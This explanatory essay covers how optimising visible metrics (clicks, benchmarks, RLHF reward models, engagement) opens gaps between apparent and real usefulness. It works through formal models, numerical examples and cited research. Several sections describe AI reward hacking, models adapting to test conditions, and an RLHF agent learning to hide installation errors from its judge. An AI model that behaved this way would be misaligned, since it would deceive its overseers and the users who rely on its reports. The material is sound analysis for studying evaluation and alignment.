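# When systems are optimised to look good: gaps between presented and actual performance

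## What does it mean for a system to look better than it is?

People usually choose between products, services and computer systems by a figure they can see, such as a click rate, a test score or an advertised accuracy. The figure stands in for how well each one serves its users, which is harder to see. When people improve, select or advertise a system based on that figure, the figure can rise without the system serving its users any better. Economists and social scientists described this problem in the 1970s, and it now matters a good deal in artificial intelligence (AI), where developers train systems directly on scores.

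A hypothetical news site has two headlines for one slot on its front page. Of every 1,000 readers who see headline A, 100 click and 30 are glad they did. Of every 1,000 who see headline B, only 60 click, but 42 are glad they did. An editor who ranks headlines by clicks will choose A, even though B pleases more readers, and can't detect the mistake from the click figures.

*Presented performance* is how good a system looks on the measure its audience sees, here the click rate. *Actual usefulness* is how well the system serves its users' purposes, judged with more time, information or independence than the presented measure allows. The *appearance gap* is the difference between the two. The click rate is also a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the editor uses in place of what they want. If the editor counts every click as a satisfied reader, the gap is 70 readers per 1,000 for A and 18 for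 B.

Subtraction like that works only when both quantities share a unit, and often they don't. The gap then has to be identified in other ways, such as when the visible measure rises but users are no better off, or when a more careful judge reverses the ranking of two systems. A gap doesn't always lead to a wrong choice. If 43% of A's clickers were glad, A would please 43 readers and the click ranking would be right, even though most of A's clicks would still disappoint.

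### Three routes to a gap

A gap between presented and actual performance can open during training, when someone chooses between finished versions, or at publication. The news site could go wrong at any of these stages.

Suppose a website uses a model to write headlines and adjusts the model after each batch of clicks. Whatever draws clicks becomes more common in the headlines, including withholding the one fact readers want, even though nobody programmed the model to do that.

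Now suppose twenty journalists each write a headline without thinking about clicks, and the editor tests all twenty and keeps the one that gets the most clicks. No headline has changed in response to the test, but the winner is likely to be unusually good at drawing clicks, or to have drawn more of them by chance.

The site could also run ten reader surveys, find satisfaction rates between 40% and 65%, and show advertisers only the 65% result. This is *selective disclosure*, which means running several tests or versions and publishing only the favourable results. The headlines are as useful as before, and releasing the other nine surveys would close the gap. But more disclosure would not fix a model that already writes misleading headlines.

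None of this requires an intent to deceive. The editor who keeps the top scorer may sincerely believe it is the best, and whoever dropped the nine surveys may have thought their samples were poor. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* attributes web advertisements with pictures of earwax or toenail fungus, almost certainly, to automatic optimisation of click rates. So few people click on any advertisement that a revolting one can count as a success if 0.1% click on it out of morbid curiosity. The system does not measure how many people recoil and leave the page. No one had to intend to disgust people for this to happen, although advertisers have since learned to exploit it.

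Optimising a system to look good creates a gap that makes it look better than it is, and more effort on the visible measure can widen that gap. Random error has no such bias. A small survey will overstate satisfaction about as often as it understates it, and averaging many surveys shrinks the error.

Fraud requires knowing that a system looks better than it is. Volkswagen's engineers knew this when they wrote software that detected an emissions test and cut the car's pollution until the test ended. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (Gal, 2024) recounts that on the road the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at 40 times the US limit. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco) warns that AI developers could do the same on purpose, and adds that a model can also adapt to test conditions without anyone directing it to. Selective disclosure is a borderline case, because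 a firm that publishes only the best of ten results knows about the other nine but may not have reported any false numbers.

### Where the visible scores come from

A *recommender* is software that decides which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. On a large social platform, it first narrows the available posts to a few hundred candidates. It then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, mostly from how similar users responded to similar posts, and puts the likeliest near the top. *Engagement* means recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives a practical reason for relying on engagement. A company may want contented users who keep coming back, but it has no good way to measure how a single post affects that, whereas it can record engagement with every post immediately. Platforms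 do change proxies when one works poorly. YouTube ranked by click rate until 2012, got many clickbait thumbnails, and switched to expected watch time. Ranking by predicted engagement has remained the basic design. X, formerly Twitter, published its ranking code in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The notes in xAI's *X algorithm* describe a post's final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities.

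An *A/B test* is a randomised experiment on live users. The company randomly assigns each user to version A or version B, then compares the two groups on a chosen measure. Since only chance decided who saw what, a difference too large for chance to explain must come from the versions. The test reliably shows which version does better on that measure, but not on others. A test of the two invented headlines would correctly show that A gets more clicks. If the editor also asked everyone who clicked whether they were glad they had, the same experiment could favour B.

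A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI models. The score is often the share of questions a model answers correctly. A *leaderboard* ranks models publicly by such scores, or by users' votes between rival answers. *Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It spoils the comparison because the model can score well from memory. Gal, who has helped to run several public competitions, says organisers usually defend against this by giving entrants one set of examples to build on, keeping a second set hidden for the public ranking, and holding back a third for the final result. The third set is necessary because entrants can tune their systems to the hidden ranking questions without seeing them, by submitting repeatedly and noting whether the score went up.

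*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the usual version, raters see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, which the developers fit so that the probability of a rater preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). An answer that scores one point higher than another therefore has about a 73% chance of being preferred. Finally, the developers adjust the original model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for straying far from its earlier behaviour. The rater's preference, often formed in minutes, is a proxy for usefulness, and the reward model's score is a proxy for that preference. An answer can improve on either measure without becoming more useful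 to the user. Raising the score without achieving what its designers wanted to measure is called *reward hacking*.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two sayings from the 1970s come up whenever people discuss these problems, and writers often treat them as one.

Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted 1984) for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. The paper dealt with Britain's unhappy experience with a new approach to monetary policy. Central banks were starting to guide policy by the money supply, and each picked the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and so with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property bust explained some of that, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures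 the banks had chosen as targets. This led him to the law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes".

In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He gives two reasons why statistical relationships fail when authorities use them to set targets: people change their behaviour to meet a target, and authorities that have announced one want to be able to claim success. The best-known wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was discussing examinations. The more everyone expects students to get an upper second-class degree, the less anyone can learn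 from that degree about a particular student.

Goodhart returned to the idea nearly fifty years later in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which considers a statistician who fits a prediction model, such as a credit score, to honest past data and then publishes it. Applicants can then alter their details to look better. If shifting an input by *a* costs (c/2)a², and the input has a weight of β in the model, an applicant does best to shift it by β/c, which inflates the score by β²/c. Doubling the weight therefore quadruples the inflation. A statistician who knows the costs can make the predictions accurate again by subtracting the expected inflation from everyone's score. Applicants still bear the cost of manipulation, because anyone who stopped would look worse than they are.

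In a mid-1970s paper on how the United States had assessed planned social change, the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of the paper's examples, a schools experiment in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test items. In another, police forces were under pressure to solve more crimes, and a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which, by one researcher's account, the burglar had probably not committed.

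The second half of Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's law, because it covers damage to the process being measured as well as to the measure. When a central bank's monetary target stops tracking inflation, the bank loses a useful indicator. In Texarkana, the test stopped being a useful measure and the teaching also got worse. Gasser and colleagues credit Goodhart with the observation that people who know how they are assessed start optimising for the metric. This is a fair description of many AI benchmarks, but it is closer to what Campbell wrote.

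Both laws describe tendencies, and Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. They don't specify how large the gap will be, or imply that every measure becomes unreliable. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable under ordinary teaching, and named the census and the cost-of-living index as indicators that had held up fairly well.

### Why actual usefulness is hard to measure

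The editor cannot simply rank by usefulness, partly because no one can observe it directly the way they can observe a click. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a person may reply to a post out of anger, click on it only to find out what it is, or watch a video out of temptation. They treat the value of a recommendation as something researchers must infer from behaviour through an explicit model, as political scientists do with ideology. They also accept that anyone who believes engagement and value differ cannot use engagement figures to show that a new ranking is more valuable.

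Even experts who know what they want can struggle to write it down. Gal helped to organise a competition for software that marks brain tumours on scans and flags where it is unsure. A program that never finds a tumour would satisfy a rule against marking healthy tissue as tumour. The organisers spent many rounds closing such loopholes before launch, and entrants then found more.

A difference in usefulness also takes more data to detect. In the headline example, an experiment with conventional settings (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) needs roughly 720 readers per headline to show that A gets more clicks. Showing that B pleases more people takes about 3,800 readers per headline, even if everyone who clicks answers the question.

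In practice, researchers ask again later, ask someone better informed, run an experiment on an outcome that matters, or check against answers they already have. A later survey records *stated preference*, which is what users say they want when asked, rather than what their behaviour suggests. It gives people time to regret a click, but many won't reply, and those who do may describe the person they would like to be. Expert reviewers catch mistakes that casual users miss, but they are slow and expensive, and a polished answer can sway them too.

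A randomised trial has the same logic as an A/B test but measures an outcome closer to the user's purpose, such as whether people with an AI tool finish their work sooner than people without it. The trial can take months, and the developer may have replaced the tool by then. Checking against known answers is quick and exact, but it works only for questions with settled answers, and those answers can end up in training data once they are public.

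Measures such as reader surveys and expert verdicts are also proxies. A reader who was glad to have read an article may later learn that it was wrong. These measures deserve more trust than a click rate mainly because the people judging have more time or knowledge, and because in most cases nobody has yet tuned the system to do well on them. The second advantage weakens once developers start training on them.

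## Why does optimising a visible measure open a gap?

When someone optimises a visible score, what users lose depends on how the score goes up. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort the possibilities into four types. In *regressional* Goodhart, someone picks the option with the best score, along with whatever luck went into that score. In *extremal* Goodhart, the search reaches unusual options where the old link between score and goal no longer holds, much as a wind gauge can misread a gale stronger than it was designed to measure. In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the score without advancing the goal, like a teacher who alters pupils' marks. In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people respond to the measure for their own ends. The standard example, possibly a legend, is a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people in India to breed the snakes.

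The types often occur together. Luck is the simplest to analyse.

### Picking the highest score

Suppose a developer tests several finished versions of a model. Each version's score is S = U + X, where U is its usefulness and X is error, such as luck in which questions came up. Assume U and X are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances σ_U² and σ_X². The developer wants to know how useful a version with score s is likely to be.

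To find out, split usefulness into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, U = kS + R, and choose k so that R is uncorrelated with S. This requires k to equal the covariance of U and S divided by the variance of S. Since U and X are independent, the covariance is σ_U² and the variance of S is σ_U² + σ_X². With normal variables, a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score is also independent of it, so it averages zero at every score. This leaves

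expected usefulness given score s = s × σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_X²).

If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half, and scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 27 draws from a normal distribution lies about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean on average. The best-scoring of 27 versions therefore has an average score of about 2.8 and an average true value of about 1.4.

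Selection has still helped the developer, because the chosen version is more useful than an average one, which is worth 0. A perfect test would have found a version worth about 2.0, so the noise reduced the gain. The winner's inflated score misleads anyone comparing it with a product whose maker tested it once. A rival worth 1.8 would score 1.8 on average and look a full point worse than the winner, although it is the better product. Some developers have privately tested many versions on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, before publication.

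Testing more versions increases both the winner's usefulness and the gap between its score and its usefulness. The best of 4 versions scores about 1.5 and has a usefulness of 0.7, while the best of 16 scores 2.5 and has a usefulness of 1.25. A longer test shrinks the gap. With four times as many questions, the error variance falls to a quarter, and the ratio of usefulness to score rises to 0.8. The best of 27 then scores 2.2 and has a usefulness of 1.8.

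*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this gap in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current instructions on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 other questions. When the system used 16 questions to choose between versions, its final score on them was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the 600. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

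Selection can also do harm if the candidates are mostly worse than what they would replace. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs were real improvements. If all the candidates are slightly harmful and hardly differ, a lucky score will sometimes get one accepted. With new test questions each round, quality then drifts down while every accepted change shows a measured gain. Hu and Tang saw a decline in their exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered runs.

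The formula also gives a correction, which is to multiply the winner's lead by the fraction. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest type to beat for this reason. When Hu and Tang applied a correction of this kind to winners chosen on 16 questions, the average lead went from 5.0 points off the true figure to within 0.6 points of it. The correction makes the reported figure more accurate, but it doesn't necessarily help find better versions. None of the stricter acceptance rules Hu and Tang tried did better over whole runs than simply keeping the top scorer.

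### When a few errors are enormous

With normal errors, half of a high score reflects usefulness, however high the score, because very large errors are extremely rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, if the chance is proportional to 1/x², doubling x only cuts it to a quarter. A scoring bug that occasionally awards a huge number of points could produce such errors.

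If usefulness is still normal with variance 1 and the chance of an error above x is c/x² for large x, useful versions are barely more likely than useless ones to get a very high score. A version with usefulness u scores above t only if its error exceeds t − u. The chance of that is c/(t − u)², or roughly (c/t²)(1 + 2u/t) when t is large, and the term 2u/t is then tiny. The expected usefulness of versions scoring above t is about 2/t, which is 0.1 when t is 20 and 0.01 when t is 200. With normal errors of variance 1, a version scoring above 20 would have an expected usefulness of about 10, although in practice no version would score that high.

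Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove the general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Suppose usefulness and error are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the one above) and usefulness has a sufficiently thinner tail, the expected usefulness of whatever passes falls back to the average without selection as the required score rises without limit. If the error instead has a thin enough tail and usefulness has no upper limit, expected usefulness rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, a higher score goes with lower usefulness among the top scores. The 2/t in the example likewise shrinks as t grows.

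Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on the penalty in RLHF for straying from earlier behaviour. This penalty is usually based on the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares how likely the old and new models are to give each answer. Suppose the old model gives a certain kind of answer once in a million times, and a faulty reward model scores it at 1,000. If training raises its frequency to once in a thousand, the average reward goes up by about 1. The divergence is only about 0.006, because 999 answers in 1,000 are unchanged. If reward errors are heavy-tailed, a model can therefore get arbitrarily high reward with almost no penalty, without becoming more useful.

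This doesn't seem to describe the reward models they examined. They used one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. Scores for random text were harder to classify. A thin-tailed reward suggests thin-tailed error but does not prove it, and later reward models could differ. Their reassuring theorems also require the error to be independent of usefulness, which they think is probably false in practice.

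Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that requirement. If usefulness has variance a, error has variance b, and their covariance is c, the fraction of a very high score that reflects usefulness becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). When usefulness varies more than error, the fraction is always positive, so selection still helps. When error varies more, the fraction can be negative. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, and a version that scores 2 points above average is half a point less useful than average.

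A negative relationship between usefulness and error does more harm when errors are heavy-tailed. In another of Majka and El-Mhamdi's cases, usefulness averages 1 and large errors occur mainly in versions with very little usefulness. If the chance of an error above x is again 1/x², versions that score above 20 have an average usefulness of only about 0.0025, so selecting for the score is worse than choosing at random.

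### Moving effort from substance to polish

Error and usefulness can easily become negatively related when people have to divide their effort between looking good and being useful. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study this as a problem of pay. If a school rewards teachers for test results, they may spend more time drilling basic skills and less time encouraging curiosity, which the tests don't cover. A reward for one task changes how people divide their time as well as how hard they work.

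A small example illustrates the possible damage. A developer has one unit of effort and spends a share p on polish and the rest on substance. Usefulness is √(1 − p) and the score is √(1 − p) + 2√p, where the square roots give each kind of effort diminishing returns. The score is highest when a little more effort on either would raise it equally, which happens when 1/√p = 1/(2√(1 − p)), so p = 0.8.

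| Effort spent on polish | Score | Usefulness | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 1.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 2.12 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 2.24 | 0.45 | 1.79 |

A developer who maximises the score more than doubles it but loses over half the usefulness. The first part of the increase sacrifices little usefulness. Moving 20% of effort into polish raises the score by 0.79 and reduces usefulness by 0.11. Raising that share from 20% to 80% adds only another 0.45 to the score and reduces usefulness by another 0.45.

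The score here contains no luck, so a thousand repetitions of the test would all give 2.24, and the product gets worse as the developer works harder on the score. In the earlier example of picking the best of 27 versions, a higher score did mean a more useful version, and a longer test would have shrunk the gap.

The example keeps total effort fixed, but incentives may change it. If the prospect of a high score led the developer to put in five units of effort instead of one, with 80% still going on polish, usefulness would be √(0.2 × 5) = 1, the same as at the start. Any further effort, split the same way, would leave users better off than they would have been without the score.

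Holmstrom and Milgrom calculate how strongly an employer should reward the measured task. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of an extra unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ the value of an extra unit on a task that nobody can measure. Let s be the effort the worker takes away from the unmeasured task for each unit added to the measured one. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus rate is B₁ − sB₂. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1, the best rate is 1 when the tasks don't affect each other, 0.5 when s is 0.5, and zero when each unit of effort added to one task takes a full unit from the other. When doing one task makes the other easier, s is negative and the best rate is above 1.

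Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and such clauses are normal in commercial construction. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that a homeowner who paid for speed might get it at the expense of care, whereas commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. In their model, if the unmeasured part of the job is essential, the best contract pays a fixed fee and no bonus.

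Polish can crowd out substance without anyone choosing that trade. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers are longer, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training against that reward model then produces longer answers that are no better. People who write posts or make videos for feeds ranked by engagement face a similar choice between substance and whatever draws a response.

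### Leaving things out of the measure

In the polish example, part of the score was worthless to users. A gap can also open when users value everything in the score, if it leaves out other things they value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) illustrates this with a recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Usefulness is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four quantities can add up to at most 100. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers optimise only the sum of revenue and engagement quality.

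Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total usefulness of 16. As the system gives up diversity and well-being to raise the other two, total usefulness rises at first, peaking at 20 when all four stand at 5. The designers' measure, which counts only revenue and engagement quality, is then 10. It can keep rising to a maximum of 14.1, when revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 each and diversity and well-being have fallen to zero. Total usefulness is then also 14.1, lower than when optimisation began. Designers who looked only at their measure would have seen it rise steadily from 2 to 14.1.

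The loss is limited here because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of usefulness, the set of possible states at or above that level must be compact.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For any level of usefulness, however low, optimisation will end up at or below it if the floor on that attribute is low enough. This holds for any continuous measure that rises with each attribute it includes and leaves at least one out. Diminishing returns are a common reason the first condition holds. The more revenue a platform already has, the less a further increase is worth compared with what it displaces.

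The proof also assumes that the optimiser pushes the measure as far as it will go and that the attributes compete for shared resources. It doesn't apply if the system can hold the omitted attributes fixed, because every gain on a properly chosen measure is then a gain in usefulness. It also doesn't apply if people keep revising the measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that small steps are safe if the optimiser doesn't waste resources and the measure covers whichever attributes currently give the most usefulness for the resources they take up. In the recommender example, revenue and engagement quality are the right things to measure at the start, because the feed has so little of either. That stops being true when all four attributes reach 5, which is where usefulness peaks. To notice that point, the designers would need to keep some track of the attributes they found too hard to measure.

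### Judging from partial evidence

A measure can include everything that matters and still go wrong if the people applying it see only part of what happened. Someone rating an AI agent's work, for example, may have only a log of its actions or the agent's own summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when raters have this kind of partial view.

Let G be the true value of what an agent did, and G_obs the value that a judge infers from what is visible. The *overestimation error* is G_obs − G when that is positive and zero otherwise. The *underestimation error* is G − G_obs when that is positive and zero otherwise. Training on the judge's ratings favours behaviour with the highest average G_obs. Lang and colleagues compare that behaviour with the behaviour that is truly best, and define two ways it can fail:

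- *Deceptive inflation* means that the agent gets a higher rating and the judge overestimates its work by more.
- *Overjustification* means that the agent's work is truly worth less and the judge underestimates it by less. The agent has spent something valuable on making its work look as good as it is.

When the best-rated behaviour differs from the truly best behaviour, the best-rated one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, as long as the same events always look the same to the judge. A behaviour's average rating minus its average true value always equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The best-rated behaviour has a higher rating and a lower true value than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. Its overestimation error must therefore be higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error must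 be lower, which is overjustification.

Their main example is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. A failed installation is worth −2 if the error is visible and −3 if it is hidden, because the user then doesn't know there is anything to fix. When the log is empty, the judge thinks there is a probability q that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it never tried the installation, which is worth 0. The judge therefore rates an empty log at −3q, which is better than −2 whenever q is below two thirds. At q = 0.5, the hidden failure is rated −1.5 and the visible one −2, so training teaches the agent to hide errors.

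Making the judge more suspicious does not always help. In one simulation by Lang and colleagues, the judge was 90% sure that an empty log meant a hidden failure. The agent learned to attempt an installation it should have skipped, because doing nothing looked bad. In another, a suspicious judge led the agent to produce long logs that the judge would have preferred not to read. The judges were simulated and the settings deliberately simple, so these results show how this can happen but not how common it is.

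The gap disappears if the judge knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it, which the researchers consider unrealistic. They also tried giving the training procedure information about what the judge could see and believed. This produced the best behaviour in three of four simulated cases, though they attributed one of those three to luck.

### Publishing only the good results

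The judge in the installation example goes wrong by holding a fixed belief about what an empty log means. An audience that considers why it is seeing nothing can do much better. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot misstate them, and a buyer who knows the salesman wants to sell as much as possible.

Suppose a product's quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and every seller has proof of it. If buyers treat silence as a sign of average quality, 3, sellers of products rated 4 or 5 will show their proof. The remaining products are rated 1, 2 or 3 and average 2, so sellers with a 3 do better by disclosing. That leaves 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 disclose as well. Buyers end up assuming that a silent seller has the worst possible product. Milgrom proves that when buyers reason this way,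 the seller reveals everything relevant to the purchase, so selective disclosure opens no gap under these conditions.

The protection depends on buyers knowing that the seller has something to hide. Suppose half of all sellers have never tested their product, and buyers can't tell which. Sellers who have tested theirs and found it to be a 1 or 2 stay silent alongside the untested ones, and a silent seller's product is worth about 2.6 on average. A seller who knows that the product is a 1 can therefore pass it off as a 2.6. Milgrom's proof assumes that buyers can detect any withholding. He suggests studying a case where buyers can't verify how many facts a salesman has, but doesn't pursue it.

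That case matters for test scores. If a firm runs ten equally good surveys and publishes the best, the result will be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Readers can allow for this only if they know about the other nine. A firm that ran only one survey also suffers, because it can't easily prove there weren't nine others.

The argument also fails if sellers can lie without being caught, if proof is expensive to provide, or if buyers don't consider the seller's motives. Limited attention has a milder effect. If a buyer can take in only three facts out of ten, the seller shows the three best. Milgrom's sceptical buyer assumes that the other seven are no better than the worst of the three, but still learns less than from full disclosure. A less sceptical buyer will think the product is better than it is.

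### When gaps should be small

Gaps due to luck should be small when the options differ widely in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulate a choice among three options whose estimated values contain random error. When the options are equally good, the chosen one disappoints by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average. When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, these figures are 0.07 and 98%. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a programming error, so the problem persists at larger differences than they first thought. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe the same pattern in large-scale online experiments.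 The bias grows with the noise and with how high a result must be to count as a success, and it shrinks as the true effect gets larger.

Leaderboards should be more reliable for distinguishing a strong model from a weak one than for ranking close rivals. They should also be more reliable when scores have a ceiling, because it rules out the enormous errors that make selecting hard for high scores useless. A ceiling doesn't stop people from moving effort into polish, however. The gap this creates should be small when the easiest way to raise the score is to do the work well, or when work on the measured task also improves the unmeasured one.

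Stopping early should help too. In both the polish and recommender examples, most of the harm came late. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a general version called "Goldilocks' Law". However little information designers give an AI agent about what they want, optimising some imperfect measure will improve on the present state of affairs, provided they limit the agent's capabilities enough and some courses of action really are better than others. A sufficiently capable agent that fully optimises the measure causes a catastrophe, unless the designers have specified it in astronomical detail. The theorem establishes that a safe amount of optimisation exists, but finding it in practice requires an independent check on usefulness.

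A second test can help show which kind of gap there is. If the developer in the first example retested the winner of the 27 versions on new questions, its score would fall from 2.8 to about 1.4 on average, because the luck in its first score wouldn't carry over. The product with 80% polish would score 2.24 again. To expose that gap, the developer would need a test that polish doesn't affect, such as whether people who use the product get their work done.

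## Does ranking by engagement give users what they want?

Researchers can check for this kind of gap in social media feeds fairly directly by asking users which posts they wanted to see and comparing the answers with what the ranking chose. In a 2023 test on Twitter, users rated the tweets that engagement ranking chose for them slightly higher than the latest tweets from accounts they followed, but they rated the political tweets it chose lower. Two theoretical models help explain how a feed can hold users' attention without serving them much better, and when attention is a good guide to what they want.

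### Impulse and reflection

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato crisps at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may love crisps, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach. A host who goes by how fast the crisps disappear will refill it in either case. In their model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

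The user in the model has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the researchers count only the reflective side's preferences as what the user really wants. Items arrive one at a time. While the reflective side is interested, each item is worth v on average and takes up time the user could have spent on something worth W. After each item, the interest continues with probability q, which the researchers call the content's *span*. Once the interest ends, the user gains nothing more and would like to leave. But each item has a probability p of setting off an impulse to see one more, and the user can leave only after an item that doesn't. Content with a high p is *moreish*, like the crisps.

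A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. The unwanted part lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs W. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. The table shows the results for v = 3 and W = 1.

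| Feed | Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Session length | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Past the limit | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both double the session length, but one doubles the benefit to the user and the other halves it. A platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart, and an A/B test on it would favour both. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions lengthen until the user only just breaks even, at 15 items, and then abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with no net benefit.

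Moreish content can also be more enjoyable. Suppose the value of an item in the example rises with moreishness, from 3 to 3 + p. The user is then best off when p is about 0.55, with a benefit of 11.5 instead of 10. Engagement peaks when p is about 0.94, where the benefit is zero again. A platform that kept raising engagement would therefore help its users until p reached about 0.55 and harm them after that.

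The most engaging feed can differ from the best one for users in only two ways. Either it tempts users more strongly to keep scrolling on impulse, or it stays useful for longer but gives them less per item. The second can happen without any impulsive behaviour, for instance when a platform offers a long series of instructional videos where a single short one would have done.

Ruling out both problems gives the condition under which engagement is a good guide. Suppose every feed the platform could offer has a moreishness of at most a, and an average value per item within b of some typical value v₀. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a user who gets the most engaging feed instead of the best one loses at most

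2bL + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a),

where L is the average session length on the best feed. If v₀ is 3, L is 5, a is 0.05 and b is 0.1, the loss is at most about 1.2, out of a benefit of around 10. If a is 0.8, the second term alone is 12.4 and the guarantee is worthless. So maximising engagement is close to optimal when nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable.

Platforms can't observe moreishness directly, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest ways to estimate it. A platform could ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare the answers with how long they stayed. It could also ask how satisfied they were after each session. If satisfaction rises with session length and then starts to fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

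### When creators respond to the ranking

That model treats the available content as fixed. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), creators compete for recommendations, and each chooses a level of quality, Q, and a level of gaming tricks, G, such as clickbait or sensational wording. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort than quality and may take none.

One version of the model builds on Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a user. With the units simplified, a piece of content scores Q + G for engagement and gives a user a benefit of t(1 + Q) − G. Users with a higher t get more out of the content, so they put up with more tricks. The platform shows each user the highest-scoring piece that leaves them no worse off than doing something else.

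Suppose that t is 1 for everyone and that tricks are free. One creator makes a piece with a quality of 0.5 and tricks of 1, which scores 1.5 and leaves the user with a benefit of 0.5. A rival makes a piece of the same quality with tricks of 1.5, which scores 2 and wins the recommendation but leaves the user with no benefit. Rivals can use extra tricks to beat any piece that leaves users better off, so competition drives users' benefit to zero.

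Under random recommendation, creators gain no extra views from quality or tricks, so they put in no effort, and users get a benefit of 1 from basic content. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random recommendation whenever users are all alike and basic content is worth something to them. This holds even if tricks take effort.

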